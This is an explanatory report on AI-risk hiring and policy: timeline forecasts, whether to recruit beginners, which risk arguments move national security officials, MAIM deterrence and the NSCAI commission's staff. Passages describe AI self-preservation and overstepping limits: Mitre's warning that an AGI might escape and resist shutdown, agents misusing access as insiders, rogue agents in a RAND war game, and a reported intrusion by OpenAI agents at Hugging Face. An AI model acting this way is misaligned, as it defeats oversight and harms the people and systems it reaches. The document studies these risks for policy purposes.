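*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, directly challenges the multiplier of three. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought accepts that the 2027 world is more neglected and more dangerous. But in the later worlds, people worried about AI would have had time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which has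 supplied much of the field's staff, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

The note also accounts for how much a success would be worth, which Levin's method leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover, the extreme form of loss of control, is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. The two estimators put the value of that future about 30 to 50 percent higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Work in the 2027 world would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more to be equally valuable.

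This correction alone divides Levin's early multiplier of three by 1.5, leaving two, and the official still scores higher than the graduate, 0.76 to 0.65. The periods match only roughly, and the estimates are fragile. The people who made them say they could easily have ranked the 2027 world highest if they had done the exercise on a different day. The argument about growing resources could lower the multiplier more, but Forethought doesn't give a figure for it that the calculation can use.

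Forethought also concludes that leverage depends on who is acting. It says that researchers and policymakers who understand the problem deeply and can start direct work immediately should plausibly concentrate on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. A retired arms-control negotiator can start immediately, but their deep understanding is of government, and they may need months to learn enough about AI to belong in the first group. The case for hiring them quickly is strongest if they have already done that learning.

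The right weights also depend on the kind of work. Some people try to improve the future in which humans stay in control, for instance by making AI-assisted coups harder. Forethought tentatively advises them to focus on timelines as long as 2045, because their work helps only if humans don't lose control first, and it expects survival to be more likely if AI comes later. An organisation that works mainly on coups would therefore have reason to give more weight to the last period, where the graduate is strongest, while one that works on takeover could keep something like Levin's weights. Forethought also judges outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027, so its objection does little to support recruiting beginners for anyone who expects automation by then.

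### What the current forecasts measure

The importance shares depend on AI timelines, and people who publish timelines often mean different things by them. The most influential new evidence of late 2026 came from staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

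Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

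METR did not forecast when any milestone would arrive, and a doubled pace brings later milestones closer only if it lasts. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Policy staff also do work without clear answers, such as persuading two departments to share a budget, so the finding is more relevant to how soon AI will automate AI research than to how soon it will replace policy staff.

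In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to forecast dates. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

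A much larger panel gave far later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

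| Forecaster | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic's present pace on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Median 2030 |
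| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agreement that artificial general intelligence exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

METR's finding and the two forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are compatible, because AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still be unable to do a diplomat's job. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also distinguishes between AI automating AI research and progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. The METR findings moved Davidson strongly towards expecting the automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting the acceleration to follow. This distinction matters for hiring because automating AI research would bring many decisions forward, while whether progress then accelerates to superintelligence would largely determine whether a graduate could still influence decisions in 2040.

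The panel's dates are harder to reconcile with the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027 would already complete eight-hour software tasks reliably, yet the median expert gave only an even chance of that by 2030. The gap is wider for AI that can do all white-collar work. Definitions explain some of it, since a company could have such a system in private long before it is cheap, on sale and acknowledged by most of a panel. But they can't explain all of it, because the experts gave their milestone only a 25 percent chance by 2039 even assuming it comes this century, or about 20 percent overall. The panel also answered six months before METR published, and its short-range forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected AI to manage tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success, by the end of 2026. METR measured just over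 three hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey had closed. This underestimate of progress in software is a reason to put somewhat more weight on early dates than the panel did, though it doesn't show that the panel is wrong about every other profession.

Individual forecasters have often changed their timelines. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Training a graduate takes far longer than three months, so an employer that picks candidates to suit the latest median will keep changing its hiring plans before its recruits have learned the job.

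Levin's shares may need revising. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is right, a 15 percent share for the years before 2029 may be too low. Moving 15 percentage points to those years from the period after 2036 would make the official and the graduate equal, at about 0.71 each, without any adjustment for leverage. A reader who trusts the panel's dates would move points the other way and favour the graduate more strongly.

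The leader of PauseAI US, which lobbies and protests for a halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a strong plan shouldn't depend on every small change in timeline forecasts. Levin agrees that people fixate on a median year but thinks narrower estimates would still change what they ought to do. Both points apply to hiring. A funder who pays for dozens of people can support senior hires as well as new entrants and ignore most updates to the forecasts, but a think tank with one vacancy has to choose between them.

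### Whether to stop recruiting beginners

If the next few years matter most, perhaps the field should stop recruiting people at the very start of their careers. This possibility came up under Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), in which Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that many people now joining research and policy organisations would achieve more by bringing others into the field.

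Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25 percent. The funder ran the survey and found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, so the figures may overstate those organisations' influence. The figures also mostly cover people recruited between 2020 and 2022, who had more time to develop than a student recruited in 2027 may get. For example, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, first read about the subject in 2015 and started the organisation around 2023.

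One commenter proposed bringing in fewer new entrants because they expected AI to surpass top experts by 2028. They guessed that half of those who began seriously studying AI safety in the coming year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Another commenter replied that research accounts for very little of the good that people in the field do, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk. The first commenter conceded that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but still expected AI to take over the jobs of people who knew too little about AI safety to supervise AI systems well.

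That concession matters a lot for AI governance, where meetings and trust between people are a large part of the work. But it helps experienced hires, who already have that trust, at least as much as beginners.

Another reply was that short timelines are mainly an argument against recruiting school pupils, because some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for how many do. "Useful work" is also a low bar in policy, because a student can write a good comment on a draft regulation in their first year but is unlikely to know which official could get the draft changed.

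*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* takes a middle position, recommending that organizers concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. If technically skilled students can't do that in technical research, it suggests steering them towards governance, arguing that the subject is young and quick to learn. One commenter disagreed about undergraduates, having often seen them produce some of the best technical work despite knowing little about the field.

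When experienced people move into AI governance, the loss to their previous field is easy to overlook. Another commenter under Bergal's article asked why someone with ten years' experience in a different worthy cause should leave it for AI safety. Someone replied with the example of two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes don't answer the question, which matters more for an experienced hire than for a student because the experienced hire is already good at something. An AI organisation that recruits a biosecurity official should consider the loss to the biosecurity office.

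Senior staff also need juniors to support them. A former ambassador who spends the day in meetings needs someone else to read the technical reports and prepare the briefings. AI tools can do part of that work, and the employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work. But organisations also need juniors who can become the next generation of senior staff. On Greenblatt's shares, decisions made after 2036 account for 40 percent of total importance, and many people hired in their fifties today will have retired by then. An organisation that had trained nobody to replace them would have to recruit experienced people again, when governments and companies may want the same people.

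Planning for short timelines and being wrong is the smaller risk, according to a comment under *Broad Timelines*, because work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well. For example, an experienced official hired in case AI arrives in 2027 can still be teaching younger colleagues in 2032. This supports hiring experienced people first when an organisation can afford only one person, but it does not support ending the recruitment of new entrants.

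Keeping that route open can take little effort. The guide for university groups recommends that organisers document how their group works and find successors early, even if they expect advanced AI soon, because handing over an active group is much easier than restarting one that has closed. The same guide quotes a forecast that gave a 19 percent chance that AI would be able to automate 99 percent of remote jobs during 2025. This did not happen, and students who arrived that autumn still needed a group to join.

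## Which AI risk arguments persuade national security and foreign policy professionals

Experienced officials will move into AI governance only if they believe AI's risks deserve their time. Arguments about hackers, thieves and China start with an advantage because each involves an enemy, and these officials' job is to stop enemies. The argument that AI could escape human control involves no enemy in the usual sense, so advocates often compare the AI to a disloyal employee or a soldier who ignores orders. There is little evidence about which arguments change minds. The clearest shift inside the US government followed the 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos model and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents at another company that year.

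Most of the arguments appear in a short paper that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published in February 2025. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A month later, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented its five problems to a Senate subcommittee:

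- AGI could suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the enemy can't answer in kind.
- It could shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it.
- It could help nonexperts develop dangerous weapons.
- It could act on its own, in ways its designers never intended.
- The race to build it could cause a war, even if states are wrong about what it can do.

Mitre asked the senators to accept only that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be profound enough to plan for, not that it was close. Officers who have written plans for wars that will probably never happen are used to this reasoning. Sceptics can object that "plausible" is a low bar and that no government can prepare for every plausible risk, but some preparations are useful in many different crises. Backup systems for the power grid, for instance, would help against a cyberattack from any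 source.

### Misuse in cyberspace and biology

Counter-terrorism officers assess who wants to do harm and who is able to. Few people have ever met both conditions, but AI could increase the number. Mitre describes a "malicious mentor" that takes a novice through the steps of developing a weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper for the same audience, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly warn that capable AI hackers and virologists will make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

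The usual objection is that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. Mitre accepts this but answers that the practical barriers are falling too, partly because AI agents may be able to carry out some of the tasks. That reply is more convincing for cyberattacks, where every step can happen on a computer, than for biological weapons, where people still do much of the work by hand in a lab.

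Cyber officials can also point out that defenders get the same tools. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But an attacker can exploit a new flaw on the day a model finds it, while a hospital may need weeks to install the fix.

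### Theft of model weights

A developer may spend billions of dollars on a model, and a foreign state that copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove the safeguards. This argument needs the least explanation of all, since counter-intelligence officers have always guarded secrets that a spy could copy.

The argument also gives the government a job that companies can't do alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND study that found that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that American projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress.

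One objection is that an impressive model stolen this year may be ordinary by next year. A counter-intelligence officer would answer that a spy who got in once can come back. The objection is also weaker if AI takes over AI research, because a stolen model could then help build its successor.

### Competition with China

People who have spent their careers on great-power rivalry tend to see a gain for Beijing as a loss for Washington. If AGI gave its first owner a lasting military advantage, coming second could be disastrous. This argument gets officials' attention, but its premise supports both racing and negotiating, so advocates of caution can't control how officials act on it.

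Players in a RAND crisis game showed both reactions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game, in which players advised the US president after learning that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later in the game, an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who downplayed the threat to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

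President Trump argues that the United States must outpace China and has dismissed suggestions of a coordinated slowdown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* objects to racing on security grounds and calls the danger the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would upset the military balance enough to be worth racing for, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Supporters of a race reply that if one side holds back, the other will take the lead. This is a good argument against one side slowing down alone, but not against an agreement that both sides can verify.

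How much being first matters is also in doubt. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a new technology well has generally mattered more than inventing it. China may not be racing towards the same goal, either. IAPS reports that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. In RAND's game-theory model of the dispute, a government decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. Officials can use the model to see where they disagree, but not to measure how large the risks are.

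NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to stop China from getting a decisive weapon first would intensify the race that might start a war.

### Accidents and escalation between states

Diplomats and officers who studied the Cold War know that a false alarm can be as dangerous as an attack. Mitre applies this to AI, arguing that states' beliefs about a rival's AGI could matter as much as the AGI's actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon might strike first.

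*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND game, Robot Insurgency, which opens with a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to prepare to fight over Taiwan. But if an AI agent had gone rogue, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. It could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first days might turn a software disaster into a war.

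The standard objection is that nuclear-armed states have been through many crises and fear made them careful. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that the Cold War literature is still useful for thinking about AI. But strategists often assume that great powers will know how far and how fast their competitors have advanced. With AI, they may not know this, and fear is less likely to make a government careful if it can't tell what to fear.

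### The deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known attempt to turn this fear into a policy is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Because the rivals couldn't trust a promise not to develop such weapons, they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying.

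Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The name suits readers who know deterrence theory, though the two doctrines work differently. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American strikes against Iran's nuclear programme.

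"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states could credibly threaten to sabotage rival AI projects because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The paper most wants to deter the full automation of AI research, which it calls "intelligence recursion". To keep deterrence stable, states would agree on steps of increasing severity, discuss what would provoke each one, and eventually inspect one another's data centres.

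The paper also opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in 2024. By the logic of MAIM, China would see such a project as a bid for domination and try to stop it.

Much of this argument works even for readers who think rogue AI is science fiction, because a strategist only has to believe that a rival might succeed. But the proposal conflicts with what the strategist would hear from counter-intelligence colleagues, who want AI companies to secure everything. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project against sabotage can look like a drastic escalation.

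Critics have attacked almost every step of the argument. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, says in *Refining MAIM* that the original paper describes the strategic problem correctly but that its red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. MIRI also questions whether sabotage would stop a rival's progress. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably retaliate or identify an attacker.

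Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or rivals sabotage it. Suppose a successful programme is worth V, rivals would sabotage it with probability p, and sabotage would do the state harm C beyond the loss of the programme. Continuing is then worth (1 − p)V − pC, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the state only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V. If C is zero, the state should continue even when it expects to fail. If the chance of sabotage is 80 percent, C must exceed a quarter of V for the threat to work.

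Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that MAIM raises C, because a state that ignores warnings has to spend heavily on protecting its project and faces worse attacks later. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only pushed a determined state towards less dangerous methods. This reply is sensible, but it makes the doctrine sound more like harassment than the nuclear balance it is named after. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, and warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

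David Abecassis argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are months to years. They also say many of the dangers, including poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, come from the race and would exist without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces them.

### Loss of control as an insider threat

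Mitre told the senators that an AGI with advanced programming skills might "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goals. Many security professionals find this hard to take seriously, since no hostile state is behind it.

Comparing an AI agent to an insider makes the risk more familiar. An agent working in an organisation has passwords and access to files, as a trusted employee does, and may use them for something its employer never approved. Intelligence agencies assume that some of the people they have vetted will betray them, so they limit what each person can reach and keep records of what they do. These precautions don't require knowing why someone would betray the agency. For military officers, a better comparison is a unit that might not obey an order to stop, which is a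 problem whatever its reasons.

An unauthorised attack by an AI agent does the same damage whether it came from a motive or a fault, so the comparison with a human spy is useful even if software has no motives, as an engineer may object. The engineer may add that faults can be tested for and repaired, but nobody can yet guarantee that testing will find every fault. An AI agent does differ from a human spy in that it can run as thousands of copies and may not be deterred by the threat of punishment, whereas a spy is one person who fears prison.

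In the second half of the Robot Insurgency game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the cyberattack and were spreading around the world. Some asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology and how to communicate with them, as they would for a foreign leader. In all four runs, players looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up before the crisis.

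Warnings of human extinction relate less directly to these professionals' work. Trump calls them a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), although some in the administration want to rein AI in.

### What war games and personal accounts can tell

None of this establishes that the arguments work. No well-known experiment has given different AI risk arguments to different groups of security professionals and compared their opinions afterwards, and no well-known survey has tracked how officials or international relations scholars responded to these arguments. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes the political scientist James Fearon among its contributors, but a collection of essays doesn't show what the profession as a whole thinks. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the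 report of an expert workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for possible AGI or superintelligence within five years, but it cautions that not every participant necessarily agreed with the text.

War games provide better evidence of persuasion because they record what officials do with an idea. The four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency in 2025 had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But RAND invited people partly because they already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and Smith and colleagues don't report measuring players' beliefs before and after the game. The scenario also told players that rogue AI was responsible, so they had to accept this to play. The results are useful for learning what officials would ask for if they believed in loss of control, but they don't show whether the game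 made them believe in it.

The China game has a similar weakness. Players who worried about safety favoured an understanding with Beijing, but the worry may not have caused the preference. Someone who already favoured diplomacy could have stressed safety to support it.

A proper test would need more people than these games can include. Suppose 300 officers at a war college took part, with 150 reading the insider-threat argument and 150 reading a warning about extinction. If about half of all the officers then supported mandatory testing of AI models, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups. With only 17 officials, the gap could be nearly 50 points.

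In a May 2025 talk to technologists and policymakers, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon head of AI policy Mark Beall said that AGI mattered more than competition with China and might be about three years away (Beall, 2025). He distinguished the race with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants the United States to win, from humanity's race to be ready for superintelligence. He said that treating the two as the same "invites catastrophe".

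Beall's reasons come largely from a security career. While watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from a Pentagon office in 2018, Beall noticed a book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi. Beall was in the last year of a military high school on 11 September 2001 and, after serving in the war on terrorism that followed, came to see the attacks as a failure of imagination, not of data. Beall fears the same failure over AI. Beall also cites the warnings of people who build the technology, arguing that only a fool would rule out what they say.

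These reasons led to proposals that few hawks would make. Beall supports export controls and military deterrence but also wants a treaty with China, arguing that a race to AGI can't be won, "only survived". Beall thinks the government should prepare the option of nationalising AI development, too. A listener interested in the part about China would also have heard the case for cooperating with it.

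However, Beall doesn't describe a moment of changing sides or say which argument was decisive. The speech was meant to persuade, so it may give the reasons Beall expected to work on others. Beall blames officials' ignorance on some people who worried about AGI but thought it dangerous even to discuss it in Washington, in case they encouraged a race. If that is right, many officials were unmoved because they hadn't heard the arguments, rather than because they had rejected them.

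Other former officials have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Miles Taylor, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, went from working on counter-terrorism to calling AI a threat to the whole species, according to Metacast's *AI and the Collapse of State Power* (2026). Taylor stresses that AI is hard to control and that it gives dangerous abilities to people who would otherwise lack them. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Brad Carson*, Faggella introduces him by saying that listeners might wrongly expect him to see AGI purely as an arms race. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig worries more about institutions. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discusses how a bias towards the present and slow adaptation leave the security establishment unprepared.

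All four took up the subject. Officials who heard the same arguments but went back to other work, such as Russia policy, don't give interviews about it, so these accounts can't show how often the arguments succeed.

### What Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion changed

In March 2025, Mitre asked the Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. About a year later, Anthropic announced Mythos. The model fell far short of that, but its hacking abilities were real, and it drew a much faster response than any the testimony had drawn. According to Raw Story, one senior official called it a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days.

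Mythos probably succeeded where the testimony hadn't because it gave particular officials something to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise the banks, which are Treasury's business, and he could act on that without any view about AGI. The source of the warning may have helped too. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, recalls that Anthropic considered the model hazardous enough to slow its release. A company that delays its own product gives up revenue, so its warning is more credible than a think tank's, though the delay also advertises the product's power.

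Security agencies treat evidence that a tool is dangerous as evidence that they should also have it. Fear of Mythos didn't reduce agencies' demand for it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were asking in June for access and for guidance on how to use it. Parts of the NSA had access, then lost it two weeks later when the White House imposed limits.

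The second event came in July, when hundreds of coordinated AI agents from OpenAI were involved in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mythos had mainly made officials think about what hostile people could do with AI, but the intrusion reportedly deepened their concern about models operating outside human control. Advocates had struggled to make that concern vivid without a real case. By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss safeguards and risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons.

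Neither event settled the argument inside the government. In May, after Mythos, the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to shelve the first version of the executive order. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were angry and later got Trump to sign the weaker version. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the dispute, which was still going on, and some of them may want credit for having seen the danger early. We also can't know how officials who had never heard the earlier warnings would have reacted to Mythos. Some may have understood the news so quickly because someone had already explained what to look for.

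The disagreement continued into the autumn. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump's new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the person who had coordinated the administration's AI work for eight months, but by then she was no longer chief of staff. When a government's concern about AI depends on a few senior people, it can weaken as soon as they leave. Hersman's proposed permanent centre for pooling intelligence on AI threats would give work on those threats its own staff and budget.

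## How the National Security Commission on AI brought defence professionals into AI policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, gave 44 staff jobs working on AI between 2019 and 2021. At least 15 of them later joined a single successor organisation. This makes the commission a useful test of whether working briefly on AI can turn defence professionals into AI policy professionals. It is weaker evidence about recruiting for work on AI risk, because the commission mainly wanted the government to use AI sooner.

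### What Congress asked for

Representative Elise Stefanik was the key lawmaker behind the provision that created the commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. The provision became section 1051 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called Eric Schmidt about the new commission, according to AI Today (2025). Schmidt, the former Google chief who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had already run a Pentagon advisory board for two years, and he became the commission's chairman.

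Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two, and the Commerce Department chose one. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but objected that a body with so many congressional appointees couldn't belong to the executive branch, where the act had placed it.

Five commissioners ran or had run parts of large technology companies: Schmidt, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Robert Work, the vice chairman, had been deputy secretary of defense. Katharina McFarland had overseen Pentagon purchasing, and Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. The others included a former communications regulator, a university president, investors and the heads of research groups.

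The act required the commissioners to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. It also listed the risks of military use and ethical concerns as subjects, but the main task was to promote AI's development. Congress initially gave them $10 million and 22 months, according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), and later added a year.

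The commissioners kept their day jobs. They met as a full group every other month and in working groups every month, while the staff did the research. They published a first report in July 2019, interim reports that November and in October 2020, quarterly memos and a series of papers on COVID-19. This speed helped, as Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act of December 2020, three months before the final report, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). One recommendation had the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Another told the Pentagon to bring in more AI talent from companies through an existing exchange programme.

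The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The 756-page report included draft bills and executive orders that lawmakers and the White House could copy. Writing those takes people who know how Congress works, and the commission had hired some, including Jenilee Keefe Singer, one of its two directors of legislative affairs. She had worked for the House committee that controls spending and the Senate committee that oversees commerce.

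### How a temporary commission recruits

The commission's charter allowed for a staff of 26. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 44 staff, who may not all have served at once, along with 23 interns and about 60 outside contributors.

Many of the staff were on loan. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. The staff included an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. Rama Elluru came from the Patent and Trademark Office, where she was an administrative patent judge.

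Experienced professionals give up much less when they are loaned to AI policy work than when they change careers. A colonel who spends two years on a commission keeps their rank and has a job to go back to, so they can find out whether they like AI policy before giving anything up. The home agency loses a good officer for a while but can expect to get back one who understands AI. A small think tank can't offer these terms to the officer or the agency.

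Staff also learned on the job. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) lists more than 100 organisations whose representatives they met between March and October 2019, including OpenAI, Google, Palantir, the CIA, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. Staff could also learn from the commissioners, such as Horvitz, Microsoft's research director, who led the work on trustworthy and ethical AI. The commissioners served without pay, so the commission got senior technical colleagues that small policy organisations can rarely afford.

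When the commission closed on 1 October 2021, the people it had trained needed a new employer if they wanted to keep working on AI. Four days later, Schmidt announced one, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit with a similar agenda. He modelled it on a project that Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project's call for a military build-up influenced American strategy in the Cold War.

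### Where the commission's people went

Comparing the commission's lists with two versions of SCSP's team page, an earlier one and the later *Who We Are*, shows how many people moved from the commission to SCSP. Biographies and news reports identify a few more.

| Group | Total | SCSP | Government, then another think tank | Stayed at a technology company | Not traced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
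| Commissioners | 15 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Staff | 44 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Interns | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The seven commissioners are Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, Work, who sits on its board of advisors, and five expert advisers. Of the 16 staff, 15 became employees and one an adviser. At least one employee, the Air Force colonel P. J. Maykish, worked in government first, setting up a portfolio on technology competition with China at the National Security Council in 2021. Keefe Singer was a senior AI policy adviser at the Commerce Department before she joined SCSP, and Ryan Carpenter was an analyst for the director of national intelligence.

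SCSP hired 11 of the 13 commission staff who had worked in leadership, legislative affairs, operations or law, but only four of the 31 researchers and senior advisers. Some of the other researchers presumably returned to the agencies that had lent them. That could be just as valuable as moving to a think tank, because an officer who returns to the Pentagon might help write its rules on autonomous weapons. SCSP's staff list doesn't include these people, so 15 is a minimum for the number of commission staff who stayed in AI policy. The figures also don't rule out moves to AI companies.

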